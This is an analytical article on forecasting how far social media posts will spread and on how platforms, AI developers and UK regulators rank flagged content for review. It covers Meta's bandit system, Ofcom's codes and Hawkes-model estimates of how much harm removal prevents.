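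*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) tested whether early signals predict how far a photo will spread on Facebook. Most cascades stay tiny, so a model that always predicts "small" looks accurate. To avoid this, the study asked whether a cascade would double in size. It took 150,572 public photos uploaded in June 2013 that had at least five reshares, and used the first five to predict whether each photo would reach ten. About half do, because cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent near 2. At that exponent, half of the cascades that reach any given size go on to double it.

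Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was right 79.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.877, which means it gave a random photo that doubled a higher score than a random photo that didn't about 88% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
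| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the first reshares and views | 78.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| People who reshared | 73.0% |
| Shape of the cascade | 67.1% |
| Original poster | 63.7% |
| Photo and caption | 55.8% |

Speed was the best predictor, especially how quickly the later of the first five reshares came. Forecasts improved as cascades grew, so it was easier to tell whether a cascade of 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one of five would reach ten. The model did better on photos from pages, at over 80%, than on photos from ordinary users, at just under 70%.

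A photo whose reshares double once is usually still far from viral. A photo with five reshares needs ten doublings to pass 5,000, and if half of the photos double each time, about one in a thousand gets there. A forecaster who predicts the next doubling correctly 80% of the time still can't tell from the first five reshares which photo will pass 5,000.

The same team then used an image-matching program to find 983 photos that people had uploaded many times, for a total of 38,073 cascades. Typically, one or a few uploads of a photo collected most of the reshares. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all uploads do equally well and close to 1 if a single upload gets everything, was 0.79. A model that looks only at content can't predict which upload will spread, because the picture is the same each time. It might still forecast the combined reach of all the copies, which would help a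 platform that can match copies and remove them together.

Early signals predicted success much better. Given ten random uploads of the same photo, a model picked the one that would be reshared most 49.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When it was wrong, it usually ranked the most reshared upload around third. Success varied enormously for reasons unrelated to content, but the first few reshares still predicted much of that variation.

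Newer tools haven't made content much more useful for predicting virality. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) collected 46,578 memes from spring 2025, trained models on the first eight weeks and tested them on the last two. After adjusting for community size, they counted 4.73% of the memes as viral. They used Google's Gemini to label the images and text, and also trained neural networks directly on both.

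The main measure of the models' performance was PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It measures what share of a model's top picks are right as the list gets longer. Ranking posts at random scores about 0.05, the share of posts that went viral. Models given only the posts' content scored at most 0.13. Information about the author and the community gave 0.35, though it included some early signals, such as whether Reddit had moved the post from its "New" list to "Hot". Two hours of engagement data gave 0.54, and everything together gave 0.65.

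The full model scored 0.43 after 30 minutes and 0.80 after seven hours. At first it relied mostly on the author and the community, and later on how fast votes and comments arrived. The test left out posts that moderators had removed, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to harmful posts.

### A score of 0.998

In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) report much higher figures. They studied 5,660 image posts from five Reddit communities, including r/politics and r/conspiracy, and grouped them into about 1,800 cascades by matching images and crossposts. Their models predicted virality with an AUC of 0.83 for posts and 0.998 for cascades. The cascade model's inputs describe cascades that had already finished, so its AUC doesn't show that a platform could pick out nearly every viral image in advance.

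The strongest inputs were the number of posts in a cascade that software had flagged as misinformation and the number it had flagged as AI-generated. These counts partly measure how large the cascade became, since an AI-generated image that people post 27 times can have a count of 27, while one that nobody reposts can't exceed 1.

Chauhan and colleagues rate a cascade by its structural virality, the average number of steps between any two of its posts, but in their data this measures nearly the same thing as size. When Reddit recorded no link between posts, they attached each post to the one before it in time, which turns a cascade into a chain. In all four categories of content that they report, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain. In a chain of n posts, the average distance between posts is (n + 1)/3, so a model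 given the size can predict structural virality almost exactly.

The content-only version of the model (AUC 0.957) has the same problem, because it averages the text and image features over all the posts in a finished cascade. Other inputs, such as the number of communities a cascade reached, can also be calculated only after the cascade ends. A fair test would calculate every input from the first post, or from the first few hours, and then predict what came later.

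The post-level model uses only the text and image of each post, so its 0.83 doesn't have this flaw. However, it counts a post as viral if its upvotes plus comments, divided by its age in hours, are in the top 20%. Chauhan and colleagues intend this to capture an early burst of attention, but the posts were over three and a half years old on average, so the measure mostly reflects lifetime popularity. It also doesn't adjust for community size, so a model could do well by recognising posts typical of large communities, without being able to tell which of those communities' posts would take off. Dogan and colleagues, who did adjust for community size, got an AUC of at most 0.67 from content.

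### What counts as viral

Even without such leaks, results depend on what is being predicted. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero, 2026) used the same kinds of simple classifier to detect fake news and to predict virality. On EVONS, a collection of news articles, the best model had an F1 score of 0.988 for fake news and 0.312 for virality. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are right, with recall, the share of real cases caught. The virality model was right in about half of its alerts and caught only 23% of the viral articles.

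On a second collection, FakeNewsNet, the scores were 0.906 and 0.777. Virality looks much easier to predict there mainly because the researchers defined it differently. About 5% of EVONS articles counted as viral, whereas on FakeNewsNet everything above the median did, which is half of the items. In a separate check on FakeNewsNet, the median for real news stories was 19.5 likes and the threshold for the top 5% was 59,315. For fake stories, the median was 46.5 likes and the top 5% threshold was 2,828.

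How well early likes predicted virality also depended on whether the story was real. For real stories, the number of likes predicted whether a story would reach the top 5% with an AUC of 0.685 after one tweet and 0.907 after ten. For fake stories, the AUC fell from 0.661 to 0.537, which is hardly better than guessing. If that holds more widely, early signals would be weakest for some of the posts that moderators most want to catch. But more data shouldn't make a forecast worse, so the drop may be noise from a small number of very popular fakes.

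Some models predict the shape of a post's growth but not how large it will get. One, presented in *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026), was trained and tested on 434 posts from X. Its predictions could help a platform decide when to act on a post, but not which post to look at.

Like the hate speech classifiers on Twitter, the EVONS models were better at ranking items than at sorting them into two groups. A model that read only the text classified about 95% of articles correctly by labeling almost all of them non-viral, so it caught only 0.3% of the viral ones. But its AUC was 0.828, which means it scored a viral article above a non-viral one about 83% of the time.

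### One viral post in a thousand

Suppose one post in 1,000 goes viral, and a classifier catches 90% of viral posts and falsely flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 posts, it would flag 90 of the 100 that go viral and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 8.3% of its 1,089 alerts would be correct, but viral posts would still be about 83 times as common among flagged posts as among all posts.

The same classifier looks very different when viral posts are more or less common:

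| Share of posts that go viral | Alerts that are right | Compared with a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 2 times richer |
| 1 in 20 | 82.6% | 17 times richer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 83 times richer |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 89 times richer |

The first row corresponds to the doubling test on Facebook, the second is close to the Reddit memes, and the third applies to a platform that wants to find the top 0.1% of posts. The classifier's AUC would be around 0.945 in every row because AUC doesn't depend on how rare viral posts are, so it can be high even when most alerts are wrong. Dogan and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.92 after 30 minutes but a PR AUC of only 0.43.

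For a reviewer with time to check 1,089 posts, the relevant comparison is between the posts the classifier flags and any other 1,089 they could have checked. On Kuaishou, the top 0.1% of videos took 58.8% of all views. If the classifier caught 90% of such videos, and the ones it caught were typical, checking 1.1% of posts would cover about 53% of views. That is an upper limit for a forecast based on early signals, because some views happen while the platform is still collecting those signals. Some false alarms may still be worth checking, though, because a post that just misses the top 0.1% may have a large audience.

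Ranking by expected harm also requires forecasts of a post's average views, which can be far higher than its typical views. Suppose one post has a 1% chance of a million views and otherwise gets 10, while another reliably gets 500. The first has about 10,000 expected views and should rank higher, although it will get fewer views than the second 99 times out of 100. Many models in the cascade literature are trained to minimise errors in the logarithm of popularity, which pushes their forecasts towards typical outcomes. Such a model would predict about 11 views for the first post and rank it below the second. A platform therefore has to check that posts with a forecast of 10,000 views average 10,000, even if hardly any of them individually come close.

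Because only averages were reliable, Bakshy and colleagues recommended that marketers spread a campaign over many users instead of betting on a few who seemed likely to succeed. A large platform likewise spreads its reviews over many posts, but the number of posts has to be large. If each post has a 1% chance of taking off, the chance that none will is 37% for 100 posts and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 posts. A small forum that checks a few dozen posts a day might wait months before ranking them by forecast reach made a visible difference.

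Forecast errors don't average out in a single case. If a platform tells the victim of an intimate fake that the image will probably reach only 40 people, the forecast may be perfectly calibrated and still be too low by a factor of thousands for that person.

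## How do platforms and AI developers decide what to review first?

Facebook's reviewers used to work through user reports in the order they came in. By the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, the company (now Meta) had replaced that order with a ranking, according to King and Gotimer's *How We Review Content*. Software automatically removes posts it rates as almost certain to break a rule. It ranks the doubtful ones by virality, severity and likelihood of a violation, and reviewers start at the top. AI developers also have more flagged items than their staff can check, but they can't see how far any of them has spread.

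### One ranking from many risk models

Meta runs many risk models in parallel. Some are classifiers, and others are simple rules that look for certain phrases. Each gives a post a score for one kind of violation, such as nudity or hate speech. The scores aren't comparable, because 0.9 may mean that a violation is nearly certain in one model and only possible in another.

Meta's early solution was to give each type of violation a fixed number of reviewers, which couldn't keep up when violations shifted from one type to another. It then moved to a single model for all types, called Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE). That was more accurate overall, but less precise on particular violations than the specialised models, and slow to notice new trends. The system that Avadhanula and colleagues describe keeps the specialised models and learns how much weight each one deserves:

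1. A reviewer opens a post and decides which rule it breaks, if any. That decision sets the post's severity, which is 0 if the post is harmless.
2. For each risk model, the system splits the scores into ranges. In each range it uses linear regression to find the multiplier that best turns the model's scores into the severities that reviewers found.
3. When a new post arrives, the system multiplies each model's score by the matching multiplier and takes the highest result as the post's predicted severity.
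4. It updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives old decisions less and less weight, because people who post banned material keep changing how it looks.

Suppose a nudity classifier and a keyword rule both give a post 0.9. Reviewers have found an average severity of 150 in posts that scored about 0.9 on the classifier, and 30 in those that scored about 0.9 on the rule. The multipliers are then about 167 and 33, and the post's predicted severity is 150. The averages include harmless posts, which reviewers gave a severity of 0, so the predicted severity already accounts for the probability that the post is harmful. Integrity value therefore has no separate term for probability, unlike the formula for expected harm.

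Ranking each post by its highest result from any one model also makes the ranking easy to explain, because Meta can point to the model that put a post near the top. But a post that five models score as mildly suspicious ranks no higher than a post that only one model scores that way.

### Spending reviews on finding out

Meta learns how severe a post is only by reviewing it, so it can't tell whether a new risk model works if the posts that model flags never reach the top of the queue. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it, and a coin spent on an unknown machine can't be spent on the best one found so far.

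Meta's algorithm deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each multiplier. The bonus is large when reviewers have seen few posts from that model and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number they have seen. Suppose an established model's posts have an average severity of 50, based on 1,000 reviews, with a bonus of 2. A new rule's posts average 40, based on ten reviews, with a bonus of 20. The new rule's posts score 60 against 52 and go first. If their average is still 40 after 100 reviews, the bonus has fallen to about 6, and they drop behind. Reviewers have spent some time on less severe posts, but Meta now has a better estimate of how severe the new rule's posts are.

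After the final of the European football championship in 2021, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Retraining a classifier would have taken too long, so Meta's staff wrote a rule that flagged posts combining the emojis with talk of football. A bandit algorithm then learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give the rule. A platform could do the same with a newly circulating type of fake.

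But exploration only reaches posts that some risk model has scored above zero. The exploration bonus multiplies a post's score, so a score of zero stays zero however large the bonus. If every risk model gives a new kind of synthetic video a score of zero, the bandit will never send one to a reviewer.

### Ranking by speed

Meta ranks posts for review by how fast their integrity value is changing, rather than by the value itself. The idea comes from job scheduling, where the cµ rule applies to a queue of jobs that each cost money until they are finished. If c is a job's cost per hour and µ is the number of such jobs a worker can finish in an hour, the worker should take the job with the highest c × µ. For example, a job that costs 60 an hour and takes an hour scores 60, while a job that costs 40 an hour and takes half an hour scores 80. Starting with the shorter job brings the total cost to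 110, compared with 120 for starting with the longer one.

The harm a post does while it waits an hour for review is the number of views it gets in that hour times their severity. Suppose one of two equally severe fakes gets 1,000 views an hour but is fading and will get only 4,000 more, while the other gets a steady 300 an hour and will get 30,000 more. If each review takes an hour, reviewing the slower one first lets the faster one collect about 890 views while it waits, compared with about 300 for the slower one if the order is reversed.

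This ordering also makes the forecasting easier, because a Hawkes model forecasts the next hour's views far more reliably than a post's total.

The argument depends on the reviewer getting to both posts. If the reviewer has time for only one, checking the slow fake prevents 30,000 views and checking the fast one prevents 4,000. On a platform that never finishes its queue, new fast-moving posts could keep delaying the slow one until it has received most of its views. The rule works best for posts that the platform will eventually review, and worst for those near the cut-off for review.

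### Why Meta adds a constant

Meta's formula for integrity value is

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Without the constant, a post that nobody is expected to see would get no priority for review, however harmful it was. Meta tunes the constant to prevent this. The constant also protects against view forecasts that are too low, and it can account for harm that doesn't depend on views.

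The three-item queue shows how much this matters. With a constant of 1,000 views, and with the probability written out separately, the scores become:

| Item | Score without constant | Score with constant of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled AI joke | 900 | 1,800 |
| Fake war video | 200,000 | 201,000 |
| Intimate fake of a private person | 16,000 | 416,000 |

The intimate fake is now reviewed first, as it would be with any constant above about 461. Its place also depends much less on the forecast, since cutting the predicted audience from forty people to four now lowers the score by only about 3.5%.

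A single constant is still a crude way to represent harm from an item's existence, because it assumes that for every type of violation, that harm equals the harm from the same fixed number of views. That may suit an intimate deepfake, but perhaps not a scam advert, which does no harm until somebody sees it. Meta could avoid the problem by giving each type two severity numbers, one for the harm each view does and one for the harm of the item existing, but it would have to choose twice as many numbers with little evidence for any of them.

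The constant also fits awkwardly with ranking by speed. Taken literally, the scheduling rule would undo the constant's effect, because a constant adds nothing to the rate at which integrity value changes. If the war video and the intimate fake each got a tenth of their remaining views in the next hour, the war video would lose 20,000 units of value and the fake 1,600, with or without the constant. Meta may get round this, for example by treating the constant as a number of views per hour of waiting, but Avadhanula and colleagues don't explain how the constant and the scheduling rule fit together.

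### The 2021 test

Meta tested the bandit against WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021, in markets including Germany, Indonesia, Japan and North America. Reviewers checked 963,908 items ranked by the bandit and 1,184,526 ranked by WPIE. For the same reviewer capacity, the bandit's picks had 13% more integrity value (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%).

To match the bandit's 13% gain, WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year. That is roughly 390 full-time jobs, or 2.6% of the time of the 15,000 reviewers Meta had then, if each worked 2,000 hours a year. Each extra review in a ranked queue adds less value than the one before, so getting 13% more value should take at least 13% more hours. If those 780,000 hours were at least 13% of the queue's hours, the queue probably took up no more than about a fifth of all reviewing time.

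Meta stopped the test early in the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets because of world events, and left out their results. The Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August, halfway through the test. The 13% therefore reflects fairly ordinary conditions, but a system that adapts every five minutes should help most in a crisis, when banned content changes quickly.

Integrity value is an estimate of harm, not a measure of observed harm. Reviewers decided whether each post broke a rule, but Meta chose the severity of each type of violation and forecast future views with its own Hawkes model. Once Meta removes a post, nobody can check how many views it would have had. If the forecasts are twice too high for every post, the comparison between the two systems barely changes, but if they are too high only for certain kinds of post, a ranking that favours those kinds will get a better score without preventing any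 more views.

Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules, by sampling what users see, so the measure doesn't rely on forecasts. Avadhanula and colleagues don't report prevalence for the two groups in their test.

### What Meta has changed since 2025

In its public description, last updated in November 2024, Meta says it ranks posts for review by severity, virality and likelihood of violation, the same three factors as in 2020. It defines virality as how quickly people are sharing a post. The bigger changes since 2020 concern which posts enter the review queue and who reviews them.

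In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that automatic filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would act on less severe ones only after somebody reported a post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything, according to the statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. In the formula, this sets the severity of minor violations to zero until a user complains. The mislabelled joke would no longer be in the queue, and the fake war video might not be either, since Meta dropped its US fact-checking programme at the same time. Posts that filters would once have removed automatically now wait for a reviewer or stay up.

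Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) found that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by half, while prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most types of violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes Meta had made to reduce mistakes, and the company took further measures to limit it. These results do not isolate the effect of ranking, since Meta changed its rules, filters and review queue at around the same time.

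Meta then moved toward AI review in March 2026, when it announced that it would rely less on the outside contractors who had done much of its reviewing. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had already begun testing tools built on large language models. Social Media Today quoted Meta as saying that it would deploy the new systems across its apps only after they had consistently beaten its current methods. Meta expects them to be useful for repetitive reviews of graphic content and for areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics.

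Faster reviewers make the order less important, since every item waits less time. They may also change the ranking itself, because the bandit calibrates its risk models against reviewers' decisions. If a language model reviewer wrongly clears a certain kind of fake, the system records the fake's severity as zero. The risk model that flagged it then loses weight, and similar fakes move down the queue, including the queue for human reviewers. Sending people a random sample of the items that AI has cleared would help catch these mistakes, but, like the exploration bonus, it would take some reviewers away from the items with the highest scores.

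### What UK rules ask for

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, now recommends ranking factors very similar to the ones Meta chose for itself. Its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023 include a measure, ICU C5, on the order in which platforms review content. The measure applies to large platforms and to smaller ones with a significant risk of several kinds of illegal harm.

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) asks these platforms to write and apply a policy on what to review first. The policy should take account of at least three things:

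- how to keep down the number of UK users who encounter an illegal item
- how severe the harm could be, including to children, and whether the content falls into the Act's "priority" categories
- how likely the item is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger, an expert body with its own reporting channel, has reported it.

Ofcom's factors are reach, severity and probability, but it doesn't tell platforms to multiply them or how to weigh them against each other. It also counts users, while Meta counts views. If 1,000 people each watch a clip ten times, it has 10,000 views but has reached only 1,000 users. Ofcom's measure covers only illegal content. Sharing a sexual deepfake of somebody without their consent is a crime in the UK, so the intimate fake clearly counts. The joke almost certainly doesn't, and the war video might if a foreign state were behind it, but a reviewer can't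 usually tell that from the video.

The first codes took effect on 17 March 2025, and Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* shows that a new edition replaced the previous one on 2 November 2026. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* explains that a platform may use an alternative to the measures if it can show that the alternative works equally well, while the law treats a platform that follows all the relevant measures as complying with its duties. This gives companies a strong reason to have a prioritisation policy of this kind, but not necessarily to make it a good one.

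Rules for emergencies are newer. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) argues that normal moderation may not be enough, citing the online posts that helped to fuel riots after the 2024 Southport murders. Under a new measure, ICU C15, platforms need a written crisis plan. A crisis is an extraordinary situation in which a serious threat to public safety in the UK is linked to a surge in illegal content. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), the platform should choose warning signs to monitor, name a response team with senior staff, and decide in advance what it will do. It must review how the plan worked when the crisis ends or within 90 days of its start, whichever is sooner. Under a companion measure, ICU C16, large platforms at risk should keep a dedicated channel open to the police during a crisis.

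The measures cover terrorism, hate, threats and harassment, and foreign interference. They came into force on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of the Act. They were not yet in force during that summer's unrest, which began in Belfast on 9 June, the day Ofcom published its final decision, and spread to Scotland and parts of England. According to Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*, the regulator wrote to platforms the next day to remind them of their existing duties, and made clear that its role was not to order the removal of particular posts.

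Ofcom lets each platform decide how its review queue should change in a crisis. A sensible plan might give posts that call for violence a higher severity rating, or lower the threshold for acting before a review. Either change would lead to more wrong decisions. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that Ofcom had accepted a possible increase in errors.

Another proposal would make the order of the queue matter less. DIGIT reported that in 2025 Ofcom suggested platforms shouldn't recommend material that shows signs of being illegal until somebody has reviewed it. In the earlier example of a post spread mostly by the recommendation algorithm, this would cut the expected further views from 10,000 to 2,500. Innocent posts that software flagged by mistake would lose views too. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a further package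 of changes to the codes, which Ofcom submitted on 16 November 2026. These changes can't take effect until Parliament has had 40 days to object.

For intimate images, UK rules are moving away from ranking. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has expected higher-risk platforms to use hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known intimate images. Reed Smith also reports a new legal requirement to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, on which Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026. A deadline protects the person shown in an intimate fake however much harm the platform predicts, but reviewers have to make other items wait to meet it.

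### What an AI developer can see

A company that makes an image generator or chatbot can't use most of these methods, because it doesn't see the view data that a Hawkes model needs. It has to forecast reach before the content spreads, using the content itself, which is a poor predictor. Developers who release models for anyone to download and run don't even see the prompts.

If a developer can't tell which outputs will spread, its best option is to assume the same reach for all of them. The ranking then depends only on probability times severity. In the three-item queue, that gives 0.9 for the joke, 1 for the war video and 400 for the intimate fake. The fake, which has a private victim, comes first without any constant, but the war video, which may reach 200,000 people, ranks barely above the joke.

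A developer can do better by ranking accounts instead of single outputs. It's hard to tell much from one request for a fake battle scene, but someone who asks for 500 comments in the voices of fifty invented voters, in a language they don't seem to speak, probably plans to distribute them. Useful signs include how much an account produces, how repetitive its requests are and whether other accounts behave the same way at the same hours. A platform can prevent harm from the views a post has yet to receive, while a developer can mostly prevent harm from what an account would make next, because banning the account can't recall files the user has already saved.

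OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published reports on accounts that it banned for taking part in covert influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who is behind them. Its investigators look for the operation's posts on the open internet and then rate their impact on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It has six categories:

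| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms but only one community on each |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

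In May 2024 OpenAI rated five operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of them above Category 2. That August it placed an Iranian operation, which had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the US presidential election, at the low end of Category 2. Most of the operation's social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments.

These ratings suggest that AI-written text alone didn't win the campaigns an audience. But they cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and operations that hide better may reach more people. Banning the accounts may also have kept some of the campaigns small.

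The scale is also a poor guide to what to review first, because it records how far an operation has already spread, and the developer needs to know how far it will spread. It counts types of audience rather than people, so a joke that a few dozen people share in several communities on two platforms is in Category 3, while a fake war video with 200,000 views on one platform can't rise above Category 2 unless it spreads elsewhere. The intimate fake would be in Category 1 for as long as it stayed in its small group. Nimmo designed the scale for influence operations, which aim to reach new communities, and it gives investigators of those operations a common vocabulary. But the categories are only ranks, so Category 4 isn't twice as bad as Category 2, and multiplying a category by a severity score doesn't give expected harm.

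### When one company runs both

X, formerly Twitter, and the AI model Grok have the same owner, and users can ask Grok for pictures on X itself. The company can therefore see the prompt, the picture, the account that posts it, that account's followers, and the views as they arrive. In principle, it can make all three forecasts better than a separate developer or platform could. For example, if a user asks Grok to undress a woman in a photo, the company can be almost certain from the prompt that the result is harmful before anyone has seen it.

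Refusing the request is a better use of that information. A refusal takes no reviewer time and prevents both every view of the picture and any harm from its existence, so only requests that the software can't judge need to be queued for review. Meta is in a similar position because it has its own image generator.

Combining an image generator with a social platform also removes obstacles to spread. A user of a separate generator has to save the file, open another app and post it. On X, Grok could publish its picture as a reply under the victim's photo, where the victim's followers would see it. Around the start of 2026, users made very large numbers of sexualised images of real people this way, and Ofcom opened an investigation into X. The company had all the information it needed to rank the images for review, but they appeared faster than any review queue could have handled. It also stood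 to gain from the use of its generator and the attention on its feed.

Ofcom (2026) gave an update on the investigation in October and said that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content. Those reports cover what X does after users complain, so they would not show whether X had used information from Grok's prompts before the first complaint.

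## How much harm does acting early prevent?

However accurate its forecast, a platform can only prevent views that haven't happened yet. The post in the Hawkes example was getting 1,000 views an hour and was expected to get 10,000 more. Removing it immediately would prevent all 10,000, while removing it a day later would prevent about 910.

Waiting has a benefit too, because forecasts improve as a post spreads. Dogan and colleagues' forecasts for Reddit memes were far better after seven hours than after 30 minutes. But the consultant Graffius (2026), in *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts*, estimates that an average Reddit post gets half of its engagement (likes, shares and comments) within 2.5 hours. If engagement decays exponentially at that rate, 87% of it is still to come after 30 minutes and 14% after seven hours.

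Posts age at very different speeds on different platforms:

| Platform | Half-life, 2023 edition | Half-life, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| X | 24 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 18.3 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 10.6 days |

A review that takes a day comes after most of the engagement with a post on X, but very early in the life of a YouTube video. These figures are rough, and the half-life of 0 minutes that Graffius gives for TikTok can't be literally true. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) counted views instead of engagement and found a median half-life of about 80 minutes on Twitter, over three times the 2023 figure in the table. The half-life in a Hawkes model is shorter than either measure because it counts only direct responses, while they count all the engagement or views a post gets.

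### A formula for late removal

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled the effect of a removal deadline using a Hawkes process, in which each post can prompt further posts. Let n be the branching factor, the average number of posts that one post directly prompts if it stays up, and let m be the average number it prompts before the platform removes it.

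1. Without removal, counting generations as before gives an expected total of 1/(1 − n) posts, including the original.
2. If the platform removes the post at a certain age, it triggers only m others. If the platform removes each of those at the same age, they also trigger m each, and the total is 1/(1 − m).
3. Harm reduction is the share of the first total that never appears:

harm reduction = 1 − (1 − n)/(1 − m) = (n − m)/(1 − m)

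Suppose a platform removes two posts after three-quarters of their direct responses have come in. One has n = 0.8, so m = 0.6, and its expected total falls from 5 posts to 2.5, a 50% reduction. The other has n = 0.4, so m = 0.3, and its expected total falls from 1.67 posts to 1.43, a reduction of about 14%.

Removal prevents the last quarter of direct responses to both posts. Each of those responses would have led to an average of four more for the more contagious post, but only 0.67 for the other. Late removal therefore helps most with the most viral posts, where more of the harm comes from later generations of responses.

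Part of the gap arises because the formula counts the original post, which nobody can prevent once it is up. That post makes up 60% of the total in the less viral case but only 20% in the more viral one. Dividing the result by n counts only the responses, which gives 36% for the less viral case and 62.5% for the more viral one.

### A 24-hour deadline on Twitter

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their model to about 758,000 tweets from the second half of 2022. Some 479,000 carried the hashtag #climatescam, and 279,000 carried #americafirst or #americansfirst. They then calculated the effect of removing harmful tweets after 24 hours:

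| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Median branching factor | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Median half-life | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Harm reduction at 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| Same, counting only responses | 39% | 30% |

Removing a tweet after 24 hours can still reduce harm, even when the tweet's half-life is 7.5 minutes, because the model assumes that responses follow a power law. On the fitted curves, about 14% of direct responses to a #climatescam tweet and 19% of those to an #americafirst tweet arrive after the first day. With exponential decay, the harm reduction would be close to zero. The team also set one parameter, the initial waiting time, to thirty seconds instead of estimating it. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, and Haimovich and colleagues found a nearly exponential curve for Facebook views.

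The formula also assumes that the platform removes every harmful descendant on time. Usually a repost made with the platform's own button disappears along with the original, but a re-uploaded copy or a screenshot stays up until somebody finds it. For the two posts in the worked example, the share of further responses that removal prevents depends on what else comes down:

| What the platform removes | n = 0.8 | n = 0.4 |
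|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 25% | 25% |
| The post, and each descendant at the same age | 62.5% | 36% |
| The post and all its descendants at once | 76% | 44% |

The last row assumes exponential decay, under which the share still to come is 0.25 to the power 1 − n. If the platform removes only the post itself, acting on viral posts no longer prevents a larger percentage of the spread, although a quarter of a large cascade is still more than a quarter of a small one. Acting late helps much more if the platform can also find copies of the fake.

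Schneider and Rizoiu also assume that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread the same way. They used every tweet with the hashtags, including any that mocked them, and nobody labelled which ones were harmful. If only half of the responses to a harmful #climatescam tweet are themselves harmful, the branching factor for harm is 0.375 instead of 0.75, and the 24-hour reduction falls from 29% to about 8%. If harmful tweets are more contagious than the rest, the reduction rises above 29%.

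### How late platforms are

Most platforms take much longer than 24 hours to remove illegal content. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the time between posting and removal for about 513,000 moderation decisions from 2024 in which a platform had called the content illegal. The decisions came from a public database where platforms must explain their moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. The average delay, estimated by fitting an exponential curve, was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These estimates are too low because the real delays had longer tails than the curve.

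The averages mix very different cases. Copyright violations make up 92% of the YouTube decisions, and YouTube's hate speech cases took 12 days on average. TikTok took 6 days to remove intimate images shared without consent. The sample may also not be typical, because platforms label less than 1% of the content they moderate as illegal. It is simpler for them to say that a post broke their own rules.

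To estimate the effect of these delays, Truong and colleagues simulated about 10,000 accounts, connected as real Twitter users had been, that posted items and reshared others from their feeds. The simulated platform removed each illegal item from every feed at once, after a random delay. Compared with runs without any removal, this cut views of illegal content by 95% or more when the average delay was under nine hours, by about 60% when it was one day, and by almost nothing when it was more than a couple of weeks.

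For a one-day delay, the simulation estimates a 60% reduction from removal, while Schneider and Rizoiu's model estimates 13% to 29%. The two define the delay differently. In the simulation, one day is an average, so the platform removes over a fifth of items within six hours, while Schneider and Rizoiu's model removes everything at exactly 24 hours. The simulation also takes down all copies together. It appears to advance one day at a time, since it sets users' activity per day. If so, it can't show how much a post spreads in its first few hours. Its estimate of 95% for delays of up to nine hours is hard to believe for Twitter, where half of a typical tweet's views come within 80 minutes.

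They do disagree about very late removal. With the fitted values for #climatescam, Schneider and Rizoiu's formula still gives a reduction of about 17% for removal after two weeks, because under the power law many responses arrive later than that.

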